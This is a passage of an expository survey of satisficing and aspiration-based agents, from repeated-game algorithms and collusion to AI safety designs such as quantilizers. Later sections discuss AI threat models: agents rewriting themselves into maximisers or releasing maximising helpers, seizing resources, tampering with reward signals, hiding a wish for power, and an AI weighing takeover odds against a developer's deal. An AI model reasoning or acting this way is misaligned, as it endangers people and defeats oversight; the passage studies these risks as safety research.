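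An agent with an adaptive aspiration has another weakness, which Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, call pumping. They illustrate it with a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, −4 | −9, 9 |
| Bottom | 3, −3 | 2, −2 |

Row can guarantee itself 2 by always playing Bottom. Column plays Right until Row's aspiration drops below 2 and Row settles on Bottom. Column then plays Left for a while, which gives Row 3 per round and raises its aspiration above 2. When Column returns to Right, a payoff of 2 no longer satisfies Row, so Row starts searching again and loses 9 whenever it tries Top.

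Pumping takes more rounds against a slow learner. If Row aspires to 1.9 and λ is 0.8, a single payoff of 3 raises its aspiration to 2.12. If λ is 0.99, Column needs ten such rounds to raise it above 2. Crandall and Goodrich simulated an opponent that could see Row's aspiration and its next action, and found that Row's average payoff approached 2 as λ approached 1. Exploiting Row is harder without this information, but in a similar game the learning algorithm WoLF-PHC still held a satisficer below its guaranteed payoff when λ was 0.99, though not when it was 0.999. Stimpson and Goodrich thought a single clever opponent was unlikely to exploit a satisficer in their social dilemma, but that a coalition might manipulate it.

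Crandall and Goodrich's remedy is an algorithm called SALT, which occasionally resets its aspiration, favouring values that have led to high payoffs. If the new aspiration is no higher than the maximin value, SALT plays the maximin action until the next reset. Crandall and Goodrich proved that, whatever the other players do, SALT's long-run average payoff is very unlikely to be more than slightly below the maximin value.

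This guarantee covers only what a player can secure without randomising. In matching pennies, either side of the coin can lose, so SALT is guaranteed no more than the losing payoff. A player who tosses the coin breaks even on average. In 50 random zero-sum games, SALT lost slightly on average to WoLF-PHC and to Exp3, a regret-minimising algorithm, and beat Q-learning.

### S++: an aspiration that chooses among strategies

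Crandall's 2014 paper applies the aspiration level to whole strategies. The resulting algorithm, S++, has a set of "experts", each of which is a strategy or a learning rule. One might offer to cooperate and punish refusal, while another learns a best response. S++ works as follows:

1. It calculates each expert's potential, the highest average payoff the expert can reasonably hope to achieve.
2. It sets its aspiration to the highest of these potentials.
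3. It considers only experts whose potential is at least as high as its aspiration, and chooses among them with a satisficing rule.
4. It follows the chosen expert for several rounds, moves its aspiration towards the average payoff it received, and returns to step 3.

S++ therefore tries its most ambitious strategies first and moves to modest ones only after those have fallen short. As a safeguard, it switches to the maximin strategy if its total payoff falls too far below what the maximin value would have brought.

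In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of S++'s experts demands an average of 4 by alternating between defecting and cooperating while requiring the other player to cooperate throughout. The other player then averages 1.5, which is better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Two copies of S++ cannot both get 4. If each aspires to 4 and the failed demands bring 1 per round, their aspirations take about 40 rounds to fall to 3 with λ = 0.99, at which point an expert that offers mutual cooperation qualifies.

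This expert punishes a defection until the other player's total is lower than it would have been without the defection. A player who defects once gets 5, then at most 1 in each round of punishment. After two rounds of punishment it has at most 7, but cooperating in all three rounds would have earned it 9, so the punishment stops.

S++ is only partly a satisficer. It uses an aspiration to decide which strategies are worth trying, but it calculates many of those strategies by maximising. It also has to be given the game's payoffs and the other player's actions, which the simpler rules don't need. Its success is therefore not evidence that a payoff threshold alone is enough.

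Crandall evaluated S++ by its "disappointment", the difference between its payoff and what it would have received by always following its best expert. Disappointment accounts for how the other player would have reacted, whereas regret, the more common measure, assumes that the other player's moves would have stayed the same. For example, in 20 rounds against tit-for-tat, always cooperating yields an average of 3 per round and always defecting yields 1.2. Yet always defecting has no regret, because defecting was the better reply to tit-for-tat's actual move in every round.

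In tests with ten games and twelve other algorithms, S++ had an average disappointment below 0.05 after 1,000 rounds, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. Applying the same aspiration filter to three other algorithms for choosing experts also reduced their disappointment. The filter can be slow when modest strategies are best. For example, one of the three, EEE, did worse with the filter during its first 100 rounds against a bullying opponent, because its aspiration took time to fall.

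### The 2018 comparison

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared S++ with 24 other algorithms on 144 types of two-player, two-action game. It ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst-case performance and survival in a simulated population, for games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The table gives some of the ranks.

| Algorithm | Average payoff, 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | Mean rank, all measures |
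|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| S (S++ without the aspiration filter) | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Fictitious play | 2 | 8 | 14 | 8.1 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 | 14.4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 11 | 14 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 9 | 17 | 24 | 17.6 |

Win-stay-lose-shift is the closest of these to a fixed-threshold satisficer. It repeats an action after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it alternates between cooperating and defecting against a constant defector, so the defector exploits it, as it does the threshold-3 agent. Win-stay-lose-shift fell from ninth place in short games to 24th in long ones, where other algorithms had more time to learn how to play against it.

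Both the filter and the choice of experts contributed to S++'s success. Without the filter its mean rank was 6.4, and with a simpler set of experts it was 6.1. Fictitious play, which best-responds to the other player's past behaviour, did well in short games but much worse in long ones.

S++ exploited weaker algorithms when it could, including one that S failed to exploit consistently, so its success did not come from settling for low payoffs. Against Bully, which keeps playing for a division in its own favour, S++ learned to give way because that was its best response.

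### Playing with people

Crandall and colleagues first paired S++ with people in four games of at least 50 rounds each. These pairs reached the cooperative solution in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently, but S++ cooperated well with copies of itself.

They then developed S#, a version of S++ that can exchange messages from a fixed list before each round. It can propose a plan, threaten punishment or announce forgiveness, and its messages reflect the expert it is following. If the other player proposes a plan that could meet S#'s aspiration, S# favours experts that fit the plan. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it considers a proposal to cooperate once its aspiration is 3 or lower. It gives less weight to proposals from players who break their own proposals.

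Three studies of human players involved 220 people and 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Alternator Game without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more often than both kinds of pair. Even without messages, they did as well as those pairs did with messages.

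Crandall and colleagues attributed the difference to two behaviours. S# usually kept cooperating once cooperation was established and did what it had said it would. Many people stopped cooperating, which almost always reduced their own payoffs, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. Continuing to cooperate is typical of a satisficer, which doesn't abandon a good arrangement to look for a better one.

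S# was the only algorithm in the final study, so the experiment does not show how much the aspiration rule contributed when the partners were human. A stronger test would give the same messages to an algorithm that chose its experts by maximising. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later study, notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't talk to them. The study therefore examines cooperation without messages in the Block Dilemma, a resource-sharing game where the fair solution with the highest payoffs is riskier than other fair solutions.

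### Whether competition removes low aspirations

Two agents with thresholds of 3 earn much more when they play each other than two with thresholds of 1 do. But if agents copy whoever earns the most, whether low thresholds disappear depends on who plays whom. The table gives each row agent's long-run average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma under the stay-or-resample rule.

| | Against threshold 1 | Against threshold 3 |
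|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Threshold 3 | 1.125 | 3 |

When a threshold-1 agent meets a threshold-3 agent, defecting is a clipping action for the threshold-1 agent, so mutual cooperation lasts only in the one run in four that starts with it. In the other runs, the threshold-1 agent averages 3 and the threshold-3 agent averages 0.5. The threshold-3 agent's overall average is therefore ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 0.5 = 1.125.

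With random pairing, threshold-1 agents earn more than threshold-3 agents in any mixed population. Both types average 3 against threshold-3 agents, but threshold-1 agents earn more than threshold-3 agents when paired with a threshold-1 agent. Imitation therefore spreads the low threshold, even though this reduces the average payoff from nearly 3 towards 1.5.

Pairing agents of the same type more often can reverse this. Suppose a fraction r of meetings are always between agents of the same type and the rest are random. If r is above 0.2, agents with the high threshold earn more, whatever the mix of types.

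Pairs of satisficers also do better than pairs of other learners in some games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt tested by Crandall and Goodrich, pairs of satisficers reached the outcome worth 100 each, while pairs of Q-learning, WoLF-PHC or Exp3 agents got 50 each. In 50 random games with five actions per player, the satisficers settled within about 100 rounds, while the other learners had not settled after 15,000. But in Shapley's game, where the best arrangement is to take turns winning, satisficers never settled and averaged 33, compared with 50 for Q-learning.

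Crandall and colleagues also simulated 10,000 generations of selection, in which more successful algorithms became more common. S++ ranked first for all three game lengths, S ranked fifth, fifth and eighth, and win-stay-lose-shift ranked 12th, 20th and 24th. High initial aspirations can therefore survive competition when an agent also punishes exploitation and adapts to its opponents. These simulations compared whole algorithms, so they don't isolate the effect of the aspiration level.

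### When settling means collusion

Competition can raise firms' aspirations. The economist Huw Dixon showed this in 2000 with a model of an economy of many duopolies, markets with two firms each. Firms aspire to at least the average profit across the economy, and those that fall short try something else. In the long run, the firms in every market collude.

A simplified version of the model uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other firm. Many pairs of firms start with random choices, and each firm's threshold is the current average payoff across all pairs. The average is about 2.25 in the first round. It can never exceed 3, so two firms that both charge high prices are always satisfied. It stays above 1 as long as at least one pair is colluding, so firms undercutting each other are dissatisfied. The firms therefore behave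 exactly as if they all had a threshold of 3, and a pair needs seven further rounds on average to reach collusion.

A Cournot game illustrates the cost to customers. In this game, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. At the Nash equilibrium, each of two firms produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each firm earns 16. If each produces only 3 units, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. Together the firms gain 4, while customers lose 14 because they pay more and buy less. If each firm's threshold is a profit of 18, this is the only outcome that satisfies both.

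A maximiser could break up this arrangement by increasing its output to 4.5 units, which would raise its profit to 20.25 and reduce the other firm's to 13.5. Collusion between simple satisficers lasts only because neither firm looks for this opportunity.

Learning can also lead to collusion that maximisers have little reason to break. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study players that choose approximate best responses to their beliefs about one another's strategies. Players test these beliefs against what they observe and replace those that fail. Even when a belief passes, a player sometimes replaces it to explore, with probability

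ξ^f(V),

where ξ is between 0 and 1, V is the player's expected discounted payoff and f is an increasing function. Players who are doing well thus explore less, which is a gradual version of the satisficer's rule of staying put when satisfied. For example, with ξ = 0.01, a player for whom f(V) is 2 explores once in 10,000 tests that its belief passes, and one for whom it is 3 explores once in a million.

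The player with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to upset an outcome. As exploration and testing errors become rare, the players therefore spend nearly all their time at approximate equilibria where the lowest f(V) is as high as possible. In a repeated Cournot game, these equilibria give every firm a higher profit than the one-shot Nash equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a shared monopoly.

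Wang and Wu call collusion inevitable under these conditions, which include firms that are patient enough, remember far enough back and know one another's behaviour accurately enough. None of the firms aims to maximise joint profit. The result describes the long run and doesn't establish how quickly real pricing programs would reach collusion. It suggests that a regulator should look at how a program explores as well as the goal it is given. For instance, making one firm explore more readily at the same profit can shift the outcome in that firm's favour.

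### Language models with a target payoff

A developer can give a language model a target payoff by writing it in the model's instructions. There seems to be no direct evidence on how such agents play games. Published experiments from 2025 and 2026 that compare a target with an instruction to maximise are hard to find, although some may exist.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) compares three versions of the model Qwen 3.5-27B, each playing against itself in five repeated games. One is the unmodified model, another reasons only about the immediate round, and the third infers its opponent's strategy and evaluates plans for future rounds. The paper's theory predicts that looking ahead helps agents sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards. None of the three versions has a payoff target, so the experiment can't show whether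 a model would stop seeking higher payoffs once it reached one.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) comes closer to a useful test. It has language models play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with all the payoffs, expressed as penalties, multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Rescaling doesn't change how an expected-utility maximiser plays, but it can greatly change how an agent with a fixed target plays. In the version of the game used here, an agent with a threshold of 3 is satisfied by mutual defection if payoffs are ten times as large, because mutual defection then gives each player 10. If payoffs are a tenth as large, no outcome satisfies the agent, because the highest possible payoff is 0.5.

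Mistral Large defected more often when the stakes were higher. A consistent maximiser of the stated payoffs would not behave this way, but the behaviour isn't evidence of a target, since the model may have reasoned differently about large numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to misread the smallest payoffs when the game was in Vietnamese, and increased its penalties instead of reducing them. Experimenters who set explicit targets would therefore have to check that a model had interpreted its target correctly before treating its choices as satisficing.

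## Whether a threshold limits how hard an agent optimises

Satisficers can maintain cooperation or collusion because they don't look for something better once they have enough. This might also keep a powerful agent from pursuing a flawed goal too far.

### The case for stopping at enough

Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they give an agent a measurable goal that usually correlates with it. Suppose a company scores its customer-service software on how many cases it closes. At first, more closed cases mean more solved problems, but beyond some point the software can close more only by giving up on the hard ones. If closing n hundred cases a day is worth 10n − n² to customers, the value peaks at 25, when the software closes 500 cases a day. A maximiser that can close 1,000 will do so, and the value falls to 0. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops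 being a good one when it becomes a target.

Software that needs 400 closed cases and stops there delivers a value of 24. The designer doesn't have to know exactly where value peaks, because stopping anywhere between 300 and 700 cases delivers at least 21. But stopping at 900 delivers only 9, so the designer does need a rough idea of where closing more cases starts to reduce value. The threshold is only a minimum, so software that goes on to close 1,000 cases also meets it.

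*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, by Roland Pihlakas, draws a parallel between AI agents and living things, which use homeostasis to keep quantities such as body temperature within a safe range. Too much warmth harms the body just as too little does. Pihlakas argues that an agent whose goals have a bounded range has less reason to take extreme actions, because it has less to gain from them.

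The main hope for thresholds is that they will limit how hard an agent optimises. In a standard thought experiment, a machine with the goal of getting as many paperclips as possible has a use for all the metal on Earth. If its goal were only ten paperclips, it would have no use for an eleventh, but it might still have a use for more resources if it weren't certain of getting ten.

### Enough on average, or as certain as possible

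An expectation satisficer and a probability maximiser can both be described as wanting ten paperclips, but they treat uncertainty differently. The expectation satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, while the probability maximiser picks the plan most likely to reach its target.

Suppose utility is the number of paperclips and the expectation satisficer has a threshold of 9, which a 90% chance of ten paperclips would meet. The agent can buy some wire and bend it, or first seize the wire factory and the power station in case anything goes wrong. Either plan produces ten paperclips or none.

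| Plan | Chance of ten paperclips | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Buy some wire | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| Seize the factory and power station | 0.9999 | 9.999 |

The probability maximiser must seize the factory because doing so cuts the risk of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and it gives no weight to the harm to everyone else. Like the players in White and colleagues' Bayesian satisfaction games, this agent maximises a 0-or-1 utility. Its utility has an upper limit, but it can always use more resources to get closer to that limit. Even with ten paperclips in front of it, the agent may keep recounting them in case it has made a mistake.

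The expectation satisficer may choose either plan, because both meet its threshold and its rule doesn't rank them. If the threshold were 9.95, buying wire would no longer meet it, and this agent would have to seize the factory too.

The probability maximiser is not always more dangerous than the expectation satisficer. In a reply to a post by Stuart Armstrong discussed below, a reader imagines a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so an expectation satisficer with a threshold of 9 may accept the gamble, even though it will almost certainly get nothing. A probability maximiser that needs 9 would instead choose a plan that makes 9 for certain.

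An agent that maximises its probability of reaching a threshold will gamble at poor odds when it expects to fall short. If it needs 9 paperclips and can have either 8 for certain or a 10% chance of 9, it takes the gamble, because 8 are worth no more to it than none. Once it can be sure of 9, it refuses any risk of ending up with fewer. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes a similar switch in living organisms, whose attitude to risk can depend on whether they have currently met a goal. So a designer who has seen such an agent act cautiously with an easy target can't assume it will stay cautious with a hard one.

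### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that even an expectation satisficer offers little protection if it can rewrite itself. The argument has three steps:

1. A goal is at least as well served by an agent that maximises it as by one that satisfices. In symbols, E[U | a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists].
2. A satisficer with a plan for reaching its threshold could therefore also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the plan.
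3. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, becoming a maximiser is the easier way.

Armstrong concluded that, unless designers rule out every variant of this technique, they should assume satisficers are as likely as maximisers to be dangerous.

The first step holds if the two agents have the same information and abilities and the rest of the world treats them alike. Armstrong excluded cases in which others penalise an agent for being a maximiser, and that exclusion matters in games. Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against an opponent that can read its program and cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return. A satisficer that cooperates gets 3. If it rewrites itself as a maximiser that defects whatever the opponent does, the opponent defects too, and it gets 1. If the opponent can't see the change, it still cooperates, and the maximiser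 gets 5.

The second step shows that the rule permits the rewrite, but not that the rule favours it. A satisficer doesn't prefer 9.999 expected paperclips to 9.9, so if it can already pass the threshold, the maximiser's advantage gives it no reason to change. Several readers made this objection. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would itself satisfy the threshold, whereas remaining a satisficer might not.

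A reader called BruceyB supplied a case in which remaining a satisficer does fall short. A game-show contestant has a threshold of 9 expected paperclips. The host tosses a coin, and if the contestant loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. A satisficer who wins the toss accepts the 9 because it is enough, so before the toss she can expect only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 to get 10, and so can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. The contestant therefore has to become a maximiser before the toss to meet her threshold.

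The example works only for thresholds above 8.5 and up to 9, because a contestant who needs 8.5 or less can stay as she is, and one who needs more than 9 can't succeed either way. It also assumes that she judges each offer separately. If she could commit in advance to refusing the 9, she would reach her threshold without rewriting herself. That commitment would end with the show, whereas a contestant who had become a maximiser would remain one afterwards. Armstrong accepted that a satisficer choosing whole strategies wouldn't need the rewrite, but pointed out that in such cases it would already behave like a maximiser. That is true on the game show, where only the best strategy passes, but when several strategies pass, a satisficer can still choose a modest one.

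The third step depends on how the agent chooses among plans that pass. A satisficer has no built-in preference for easy plans. If the designer adds one, the result depends on whose steps count as effort. Writing a short program that makes paperclips without limit might take the agent ten steps, while making ten paperclips itself might take a thousand. The agent would write the program if it counted only its own steps, but would make the paperclips itself if it also counted all the program's steps.

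An agent that can't modify its own code could still build a maximising helper. One reader thought this was the real problem, because a satisficer can often reach its threshold this way, and the helper may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has enough. Armstrong agreed that it would be very hard to code a rule against an agent becoming or releasing "a maximiser or something similar". The helper needn't be a maximiser to be dangerous. A machine that copies itself and makes paperclips until someone stops it would be dangerous even if it never compared any options.

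Armstrong's conclusion is therefore too strong for a single decision, since a satisficer may pass the threshold in some harmless way. But an agent makes many decisions, and it may not be able to undo the creation of a maximiser. Suppose it chooses at random among acceptable plans, and one in 1,000 of them creates a maximiser. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of creating at least one is 63%. The rule for choosing among acceptable plans therefore matters as much to safety as the threshold. Quantilizers, which the next section covers, make that rule explicit by specifying a trusted distribution to draw from.

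### Attempts to repair the rule

Changing what the threshold applies to can remove the incentive to become a maximiser. One reader proposed giving the agent a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Such an agent would avoid turning into a paperclip maximiser, which would overshoot the range. But Armstrong objected that it is already a maximiser of a bounded utility. It could also seize the factory as long as it still made about ten paperclips, because the range limits how many it makes but not what it does to make them. Aspiration-based agents, also covered in the next section, start from a target range and add safeguards.

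An expectation satisficer that has secured a 90% chance of ten paperclips may do nothing when it later learns that its machine has broken, because it only had to find one sufficient plan. A designer might therefore require it to keep its expected utility from falling below the threshold again. Armstrong replied that the agent could then blind itself or switch itself off, because it would never have to lower its expectations if it received no more bad news.

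A designer could also give the agent many thresholds, one for each thing people care about. A plan that neglects something important would then be more likely to fail at least one. Armstrong answered that several thresholds reduce to one. If the agent needs E(U₁) > N₁ and E(U₂) > N₂, the designer can define U₃ as the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂, and require E(U₃) > 0.

The two versions aren't quite equivalent. Suppose an agent needs more than 10 apples and more than 10 pears, and plans to toss a coin and deliver either 22 apples or 22 pears. The expected number of each is 11, so the plan passes both thresholds separately. But one fruit is always missing, so U₃ is −10 whichever way the coin lands, and the plan fails the combined rule, which is stricter in this case. This doesn't rebut the reader's point that a longer list leaves fewer things for a plan to neglect, although a plan can still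 harm anything not on the list.

### Why an equilibrium is not a safety guarantee

At a satisfaction equilibrium, every player meets its threshold and none changes its action. The definition doesn't limit how extreme those actions can be. For example, two agents that each seize a power station to make sure they get enough paperclips are at a satisfaction equilibrium, as long as neither stops the other from getting enough.

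The definition also ignores effects on anyone who isn't a player. Suppose two automated tractors harvest a field, and each can drive slowly or fast. A slow tractor harvests 10 tonnes a day and kills no animals, while a fast one harvests 12 tonnes and kills four. If each tractor needs 10 tonnes, all four combinations of speeds are satisfaction equilibria. Under the stay-or-resample rule, tractors that start at random speeds never change them, and between them they kill four animals a day on average. If each needs 11 tonnes, the only equilibrium has both driving fast and killing eight animals a day, as two maximisers would.

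In this example, a low threshold allows the harmless outcome but does not ensure it, while a high threshold rules it out. If the tractors start fast, stability is worse for the animals because neither tractor has a reason to slow down. Designers who care about the animals have to make their safety part of the condition that satisfies the tractors, for instance by requiring 10 tonnes and no animal deaths.

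In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), language models control two tractors that harvest corn together in a simulated field with animals in it. The benchmark measures whether the models avoid the animals, even though this requires some sacrifice and isn't their apparent task. Measuring only the harvest would miss this. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) lists a quota among the pressures under which a model that normally protects living things may choose to destroy them. A quota is a threshold, so giving a model a threshold does not necessarily make it gentler than telling it to maximise.

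### Language models with bounded goals

Most of these arguments concern idealised agents. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models keep to a bounded goal when they have to pursue it for a long time. They gave GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku four simple tasks and ran ten trials of each, with 100 steps per trial. At every step, the model saw the current state and its reward as text and replied with the amounts it wanted to consume or harvest. The tasks were:

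- keeping one quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down
- keeping two independent quantities close to their targets
- harvesting two resources, each worth less per unit as the total grows, with a limit on the combined harvest per step
- harvesting a renewable resource without impairing its regrowth

Both models mostly succeeded with one target. With two, they sometimes kept both quantities near their targets for many steps and then pushed one far past its target. In one trial, GPT-4o-mini kept both within 10 units of their targets of 100 for the first 41 steps. It then kept adding to the second, which finished 227 above its target. In another trial, it raised its consumption by about five units at a time until it was consuming more than 300 per step, and the quantity ended 10,978 above its target. The reward fell as the quantity moved away from its target, so the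 model was not overshooting to earn a higher reward.

The harvesting task produced a similar collapse onto one goal. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but at every step from the eleventh onwards it took ten units of the first resource and none of the second. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154, when an even split would have given it about 615 of each. An explicit hint about balancing improved performance, but some trials still failed. With the renewable resource, GPT-4o-mini harvested too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much.

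Pihlakas and Kuriakose show that these failures happen, but not how often. Their tables show selected failures, and they published the logs but chose not to report aggregate scores. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averaging would hide the patterns, because runs go wrong at different steps and may favour either objective. They add that some trials succeeded to the end, but that models which go wrong usually don't recover. Both models tested date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones.

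The cause is uncertain too. The models may fall back on maximising when they are unsure, or they may continue the pattern of their own recent replies. A later revision of *BioBlue* favours the second explanation but doesn't settle why the runaway failures appear only with several objectives. Steady increases of five units look more like a continued number sequence than a search for reward. The models didn't strictly need to see their earlier replies to do these tasks, so removing the replies and checking whether the failures stop would test this explanation directly.

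*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) offers some indirect support for the second explanation. In a stock-trading simulation, recent models told to maximise profits mostly kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they were given the history of a weaker model that had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift. The goal was open-ended, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would keep to a bounded one.

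### When the agent can satisfy itself directly

An agent may also reach its threshold by tampering with the signal that measures its satisfaction. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether limiting the total reward from such a signal removes the incentive to tamper. The agents learned through PPO, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for the task, they got a reward for relieving three artificial needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors.

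Each of the three needs starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The total drive is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Each step's reward is the reduction in drive during that step, so the rewards over an episode add up to the overall fall in drive. The drive can't go below zero, so an agent can never collect more than 0.75 from its needs. Letting a need grow and then relieving it gains nothing overall, because the growth lowers the total reward by as much as the relief raises it.

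Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. Using it at the start yields the whole 0.75 at once, and reaching the goal in 17 steps, the median for the shortest route, adds about 0.98. The best policy is therefore to use the reset once or twice and still complete the task, but few agents learned to do that.

| Task and tamper action | Training runs that learned the task |
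|---|---|
| DoorKey, none | 71 of 80 |
| DoorKey, free | 2 of 80 |
| DoorKey, 0.01 per press | 3 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 0.1 per press | all |
| KeyCorridor, none | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, free | 0 of 20 |

In one DoorKey comparison, agents with only the task reward succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that also received a reward signal they could tamper with succeeded in 1 of 20. The second group's choices stayed close to random, so they were not optimising hard. The bound on the reward limited how much they could gain by tampering, as intended, but did not ensure that they learned the task.

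A better learner might find the policy that presses once and goes on to the goal. But greater ability doesn't help when the exploit scores higher under the flawed reward, and Metoyer cites work by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents exploited badly specified rewards more.

### Giving an AI enough of what it wants

An AI may also pick up preferences its developers never intended, such as wanting high scores from whatever program grades its work. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes granting such preferences when doing so takes few resources. Developers could give the AI a high score after every task, unless they caught it undermining their control, and use a small bonus to encourage good work. They wouldn't have to let these scores affect the model they deploy. The AI would then have little to gain from cheating or seizing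 control of the grader.

To find out how much is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward S and a gamble with a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome, such as no payment. They would adjust S until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two. If the cheap outcome has a utility of 1 and the neutral one has a utility of 0, then S has a utility of about 0.99.

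Now suppose that the AI believes with probability c that developers will keep their promise, and that an attempted takeover would succeed with probability p. If failure and a broken promise both leave it with 0, cooperating is worth 0.99c and a takeover is worth p. The AI cooperates as long as

p < 0.99c.

An AI that fully trusts the developers to keep their deal would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99%. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will keep it, the threshold falls to 49.5%. With no deal, an AI whose position is worth 0.2 would rebel if its chance of success were above 20%.

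This AI is still an expected-utility maximiser, so it behaves like the agent that seized the factory. It would take over if it had a 99.99% chance of success, even though the developers already give it 99% of its maximum utility. Redwood Research accepts that the approach can't contain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, and proposes it for a period when AIs can do valuable safety research but are unlikely to succeed in taking over.

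It also works only on preferences that developers can easily satisfy. In Redwood's simplified example, 90% of an AI's motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for long-term power. If developers satisfy the first wish, the second drives most of what the AI does, although the AI could still lose its high scores if they caught it. Developers would therefore need evidence that the AI didn't want long-term power before they tried this, and an AI that did want it would have good reason to hide that.

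It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. Redwood describes two trials that offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a guaranteed donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model largely denied having preferences of this kind. It chose the donation in one trial and neither option in the other. Its one choice reveals little, because a mistake in that trial made the donation at least as good as anything the gamble could give.

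An AI that already has most of what it wants may also put less effort into its work. Redwood suggests that further training could correct this, but warns that the training might make the AI harder to satisfy. Its threshold would then behave like an adaptive aspiration, and a reward that was enough before the training might no longer be enough.

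## Agent designs that limit optimisation

Because a bare threshold leaves open which acceptable plan an agent picks, several designs add a rule for making that choice.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. Its designers give it a distribution of actions that they trust, such as the actions a person might take in its place, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). With q = 0.1, it draws from the top 10% of the distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q approaches 0 it resembles a maximiser more closely.

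If the agent keeps only the top tenth of a distribution, each action it keeps becomes at most ten times as likely. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the general rule. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

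Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)·c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful, as long as the trusted distribution does little harm on average.

Suppose 90% of people asked to make paperclips would bend wire by hand, which produces 5. Another 9.99% would buy a small machine, which produces 9. The remaining 0.01% would seize a factory, which produces 10 and does 10,000 units of harm.

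| Agent | Chance of seizing the factory | Expected paperclips | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 0.01% | 5.4 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 9.0 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1% | 9.01 | 100 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 10 | 10,000 |

Both quantilizers do the maximum harm the bound allows, because the only harmful plan is also the most productive. Lowering the quantile from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the harm by ten and adds almost no paperclips, so a designer would do well to stop at 0.1.

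Taylor also showed that no other rule achieves higher expected utility than a quantilizer under the same limit on expected harm. To keep expected harm within 1/q times the original, whichever actions are harmful, an agent can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely. It maximises expected utility under that restriction by raising the probabilities of the best actions to their limits and dropping the rest, as a quantilizer does.

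### Hidden benefits and a test in three games

The bound depends on harm never being negative. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm. The average harm is zero, but if the harmful half ranks higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half and does 100 units of harm every time.

Carey worked out which strategy gives the best guarantee, depending on whether hidden benefits and hidden harms have known limits. A quantilizer gives the best guarantee if only the benefits have a known limit. If only the harms do, either plain imitation or plain maximisation gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If neither does, only imitation guarantees anything.

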